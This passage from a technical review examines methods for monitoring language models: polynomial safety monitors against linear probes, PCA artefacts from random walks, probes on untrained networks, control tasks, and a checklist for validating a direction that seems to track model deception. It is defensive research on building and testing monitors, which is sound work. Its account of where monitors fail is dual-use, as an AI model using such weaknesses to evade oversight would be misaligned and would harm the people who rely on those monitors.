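The full polynomial beat the linear probe in every model, though only barely in Qwen. The bilinear probe achieved most of that gain in Gemma and a larger gain in Llama, so the higher degrees often add little. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that scores did not always rise from one degree to the next. When they trained a polynomial up to degree 10 on Gemma, the scores levelled off.

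All the monitors scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on held-out training data, and this drop was much larger than any gain from the extra terms. In Qwen, the polynomial's advantage was 1.85 points on the held-out data and almost disappeared on the test set. A monitor that faces new kinds of attack may therefore benefit more from varied training data than from a more flexible classifier.

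Average scores can hide larger gains on particular inputs. In Gemma, the polynomial probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes. These were among the largest gains across many categories, so chance probably inflates them somewhat.

The best evidence for the non-linear terms comes from applying the Gemma monitors to ToxicChat without retraining. F1 rose from 46% with the linear probe to 58% with the polynomial. Precision rose from 33% to 44% and recall from 79% to 82%. A stricter threshold on the linear probe would have raised precision but lowered recall, so the polynomial must have ranked some prompts better. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the gain was about 3 points.

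The polynomial has about 1.4 million parameters, 257 times as many as the linear probe but a tiny fraction of the number in the model it monitors. A suitable cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small training sets, where they expect overfitting to be a greater risk.

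The polynomial also shows how much each pair of coordinates contributes to a score, but this explained little in practice. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the score was 18.11, and the two largest pair contributions were about 0.005 each.

### How much of the gain belongs to kernel PCA?

The works differ in where labels enter, and the ones with the strongest linear baselines use labels throughout.

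| Method | Role of labels | Main linear comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine kernel PCA on images | None for unfamiliar images | Ordinary PCA | Better, through scaling to length 1 |
| Curveball steering | Choose the direction in kernel space | Difference in means | Larger effect in 10 of 16 tests, smaller in 5 |
| Kernel erasure | Train the eraser | Linear erasure | Also protects against one chosen kernel |
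| RFM, one layer | Train the predictor | Linear regression | Better in 8 of 13 tests |
| Polynomial monitor | Train every term | Linear probe | Better in 4 of 4 models, by at most 1.35 points |

The supervised results can't show that kernel PCA would find the same information. Labels let an RFM or a polynomial ignore most of activation space, whereas kernel PCA ranks all the products of coordinates by variance. In the two-circle example, this ranking put the radius last of three components, but training an RFM to tell the circles apart would not favor the other two.

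Curveball steering is the only one of these methods that applies kernel PCA to a language model, and its successes are too uneven to show a general advantage. Its most impressive results come from one small model in which the baseline barely worked. None of these papers compares kernel PCA with ordinary PCA for detection on a language model's activations. A useful experiment would scale the activations the same way for both, keep the same number of components and train the same linear classifier on the scores, as Schölkopf and colleagues did for handwritten digits.

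## How can structure in the model be told from structure made by the method?

PCA, probes and kernel methods can produce orderly results from data that lack the structure a researcher is looking for. A random process can trace a smooth curve in a PCA plot, and a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. To judge a result, the researcher needs to know what the same method returns on data without that structure.

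### Waves and arches from PCA

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA makes such a walk look purposeful if it has many steps and far more dimensions than steps. After t of n steps, the score on the k-th component is proportional to

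cos(πkt/n),

and the component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The first score moves steadily from one extreme to the other, while the second turns round at the midpoint. A plot of one against the other is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

The curve is always the same because random steps in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The squared distance between two positions therefore depends only on the number of steps between them, so all such walks have almost the same Gram matrix, which determines the scores. Slow waves come first because their steps add up for longer before reversing. A wave with k half-cycles accumulates in one direction for about n/k steps, so its amplitude is proportional to 1/k and its variance to 1/k².

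Smooth data have a similar effect. In 2023 Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA finds oscillations in signals that only vary smoothly over time or space, or that contain the same event at slightly different times. Dyer and Kording (*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, 2023) point out that very different datasets can therefore share the same components, so it is hard to tell what a component means or where it came from.

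*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of timing. If a signal z(t) arrives early by a small amount τ, then

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t).

When the time shift τ varies, PCA finds a second component shaped like the derivative z′, although there is only one signal, z. This could happen if a researcher recorded a language model's refusal score at every token and ran PCA on the resulting time courses. The model might begin to refuse at the fifth token of one response and the eighth of another, and this difference in timing would produce a second component that looks like a separate process.

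The first two components form a circle whenever the similarity between two days' activations depends only on how many days apart they are and falls as that number grows. The weekday circle built earlier from seven orthogonal features is one example. The plot alone is therefore evidence only that neighbouring days have similar activations.

*The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post about these artefacts, applies the result to activations from successive layers. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, as a random walk adds a step. In a model with 32 layers, unrelated updates of equal length would put 61% of the variance in the first component and 15% in the second. Researchers have read plots of these components as showing one process that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, but a random walk could produce the same pattern.

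A commenter on the post suggests comparing the eigenvalues with those from permuted data, but the choice of permutation matters. Reordering the layers changes nothing, because PCA ignores the order of its rows. Shuffling each coordinate separately also destroys the smoothness across layers, so even a random walk would look significant. A better null model gives each layer's update a random direction, keeps its length and sums the updates again. Repeating the analysis on new prompts is not enough, because each layer may add much the same vector to every prompt, and the same artifact could then reappear.

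Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made this kind of comparison for the weights of ResNet-50 during training. The variances of most components matched those of a random walk, but the first component had more variance than the walk predicts, especially near the end of training. The excess suggests the weights moved in a consistent direction for long periods. The arch in the plot is not evidence of anything more. Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing every such curve, because in some systems the turning point has coincided with a real change in what the network was learning.

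### Linear probes on random networks

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can succeed without any learned representation. The paper considers images generated from known factors, such as an object's position. A network with random weights computes many random functions of each image. With enough of these functions, a linear probe can approximate any sufficiently smooth factor, because the probe computes a weighted sum of them. The number of functions needed grows in proportion to the number of factors divided by the permitted error.

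They propose three tests of whether the factors dominate the activations or are just one readout among many.

- Reverse predictivity turns the probe round. A linear regression predicts the activations from the factors, and the reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that it explains.
- Spectral concentration takes as many leading principal components as there are independent factors and rescales them to equal variance. It is the average share of each component's variance that the factors explain linearly.
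- Transfer trains a probe in one condition and tests it in another.

Suppose two coordinates of an activation hold two factors, and 198 others hold unrelated information with the same variance. A probe can recover both factors perfectly, but the reverse R², the share of activation variance predicted from the factors, is only 2/200, or 0.01. With r independent factors, the reverse R² can't exceed the share of variance in the first r principal components.

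To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two factors. They passed the factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small non-linear network. They trained some copies of the network to output the factors, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and left other copies random. These are the results at a width of 1,024. The transfer test used factor values further from the centre than any in the probe's training data.

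| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse predictivity distinguishes the three networks, which the probe can't do. The other two tests separate trained from random networks less clearly at this width than in narrower ones. Weight decay also helps explain when variance tracks what a network uses. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so weight decay, which penalizes them, pushes the factors into the leading components. Without weight decay, the network output the factors just as well, but more of its variance was unrelated to them.

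Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six vision transformers on artificial scenes of people and animals, using 12 positions as the factors. They drew each scene in two styles, underwater and American West. The table gives the range across the six models and across their untrained copies.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.86–0.91 | 0.45–0.74 |
| Reverse R² | 0.17–0.26 | 0.02–0.03 |
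| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.26–0.38 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Correlation when tested in the other style | 0.26–0.48 | 0.02–0.31 |

At realistic widths, probes did better on trained models. Training also gave the positions a much larger share of the variance, but still far less than they would have in a representation organised around them. Within one family of models, the larger ones had more accurate probes but a lower reverse R².

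A high reverse R² doesn't prove learning either. On a benchmark of simple shapes, an untrained model scored 0.61 and its trained counterpart only 0.09. When a few factors determine most of an image, activations that stay close to the pixels score well. On another benchmark, the raw pixels alone reached 0.84. The comparison can also depend on how the researcher encodes the factors. In two of six combinations of model and benchmark, a different encoding changed which network scored higher.

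Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful but curved representation has a low reverse R². Suppose an activation is (cos θ, sin θ) and the factor is the angle θ, running from −π to π. The activation encodes only the angle, yet the reverse R² is only 0.30. If the researcher supplies cos θ and sin θ as the factors instead, it is 1. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest using kernel PCA or an estimate of intrinsic dimension to tell a curved representation from a random one.

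A low score is even less decisive in safety work, because a useful honesty direction may account for a tiny share of the variance. The transfer test and the comparison with an untrained copy are more informative in that case. Kutluozen and colleagues say their tests would apply unchanged to language models, but they ran the tests only on vision models.

### Control tasks for flexible probes

A non-linear probe can fit more patterns than a linear one, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this flexibility by training probes on a meaningless control task, using ELMo, an early language model. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy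 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, so its small advantage isn't evidence of non-linear structure. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

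*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model really encodes the property. That goes too far, because a control task rules out only the explanations it was designed to test. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that low selectivity can also mislead. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other experiments suggested that it was the least able to learn the task by itself. Activations contain the word's identity, so a probe can do well on random tags partly by reading that identity.

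A control is most useful when it targets a likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning, once copied into another run, would recover the answer. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher testing a deception probe could similarly shuffle labels within each topic or prompt template. A probe that had learned only the topic would then score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

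### Can an unrestricted map find anything?

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test than probing. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running and learns an invertible map from activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces one variable with its value from a different input, maps the result back to activations and runs the rest of the network. The map passes the test if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

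Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers;
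- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm fits any network. Each input has its own activation, so the map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and returns an activation that leads to the required output.

In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even the last assumption proved unnecessary. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with untrained Pythia models that couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps achieved near-perfect alignment only in a fully trained model. On a different task, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy on a small untrained network. But for one of the three algorithms tried on that network, accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

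The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. It does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. But they measured their experimental results on held-out examples, and accuracy there did not expose the problem, while running the same search on an untrained network did.

Kernel PCA has less of this freedom, because the researcher fixes the kernel in advance and doesn't train it to match the model's outputs. Trying many kernels and bandwidths restores some of the freedom, and so does learning a map from kernel space back to activations, since the map could contribute to the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

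### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

A restriction on probes needs a better justification than convenience. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, base their justification on the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose two models give identical output scores on every input, and each computes those scores linearly from its final activations. Under mild conditions, an invertible affine map h′ = Ah + b then converts one model's final activations into the other's. A family of probes that can read a property in one of these models should also be able to read it in the other.

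Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, which limits how much it can fit. They prove that the only non-zero families meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

Whether a method finds a structure can depend on the coordinates used. For example, probes built from 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ can solve XOR. Rotating the coordinates by 45° turns x₁x₂ into (x₁² − x₂²)/2 or its negative, which these probes can't express, so they can no longer solve it. Probes built from all quadratics can solve it in either set of coordinates. PCA also depends on the coordinates, even though its scores are linear, because rescaling them can change its components.

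On a task that required checking whether tokens agreed, degree-2 probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than linear probes across several sizes of Pythia. This gain is much larger than that of the polynomial safety monitors in the previous section, probably because agreement depends directly on a combination of two things.

The theorem doesn't determine which degree to choose. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has millions of coefficients, enough to memorise most labelled datasets, so it still needs control tasks. The argument about equivalent models concerns the last layer, but many safety probes use activations from middle layers.

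### Features of the data or features of the model?

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and sparse autoencoders, are likely to find features of the activations instead of the features the model computes with.

One of their examples is a model with two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats them as independent. A good method would find the curve in the activations, although nothing in the model uses it. In another example, ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, but their activations vary along other directions too. PCA ranks directions by variance, which doesn't show which one the next layer uses.

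Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, had already tried to add the missing information by using gradients, working backwards from the output. At each layer, the method:

1. runs PCA, drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance;
2. computes how strongly each remaining direction affects each feature of the next layer, on every example;
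3. finds the leading directions of these gradients, drops those with almost no effect, and scales the others by the size of their effect.

The last step resembles PCA on gradients without subtracting the mean. Like a recursive feature machine, the method ignores directions that vary a lot but have no effect. However, it uses the network's own gradients instead of those of a predictor trained on labels.

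In a small transformer that adds numbers on a clock face and in an image classifier, the method found directions that mattered more to the computation than PCA's did and had fewer interactions between layers. It brought no substantial improvement on GPT-2 small or on a tiny model trained on children's stories. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the current version doesn't work for large language models. The method's first step also drops directions with almost no variance, so it could lose a rare feature before measuring that feature's effect.

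Critics of the argument reply that researchers can test each candidate feature by changing it and watching the output. The Apollo researchers answer that this test already uses information from outside the layer, which they say any good decomposition needs. Critics also argue that a decomposition can be useful without matching the model's own. If a model represents colour and shape separately, people can still learn something true about what it represents from a "red square" feature. They add that researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether a model is safe, because the same weights may be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another.

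The argument rests on toy examples, so it doesn't show how much of the structure in a real model's activations goes unused. Unused structure is mainly a problem for steering a model or explaining why it acted as it did, because both need a feature that later layers use.

### A sequence of checks

Suppose PCA or a kernel method has produced a direction or curve that seems to track deception. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

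1. Run the whole procedure on a null model. For a probe, use an untrained copy of the network and labels shuffled within each topic. For a sequence of layers or training checkpoints, use a random walk with the same step lengths. For a cluster or curve in pooled activations, draw Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. Ordinary PCA gives these samples the same components, apart from sampling error, so only the pattern of scores can show that the real data contain something more. Kernel PCA needs this comparison most, because a polynomial kernel can bend even Gaussian data into an arch.

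2. Fix the direction, its sign and any threshold, then test on a different distribution. Held-out examples from the same template aren't enough. If the direction came from short factual statements, the test could use long conversations in which the model has a reason to mislead. Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's own mean before testing transfer, which checks the direction but not the threshold. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may have no such mean to subtract, so its developers should also report results without that step.

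3. Compare the result with simpler methods that received the same amount of tuning. A classifier that counts words shows how much vocabulary alone reveals. A difference in means or a linear probe shows whether PCA added anything, and the same kernel procedure with a linear kernel shows whether the curvature did. For a proposed curve, the fair comparison is a flat subspace with the same number of dimensions.

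4. Intervene on the model. Change the activations along the direction, and compare the effect with that of random directions that disturb the model's other predictions equally. For a curve, compare a move along it with a straight move between the same two points. Keep the intervention simple, since a flexible learned map can produce the behaviour by itself. If the direction passes the first three checks and fails this one, it may still work as a monitor, but there is no good reason to steer with it.
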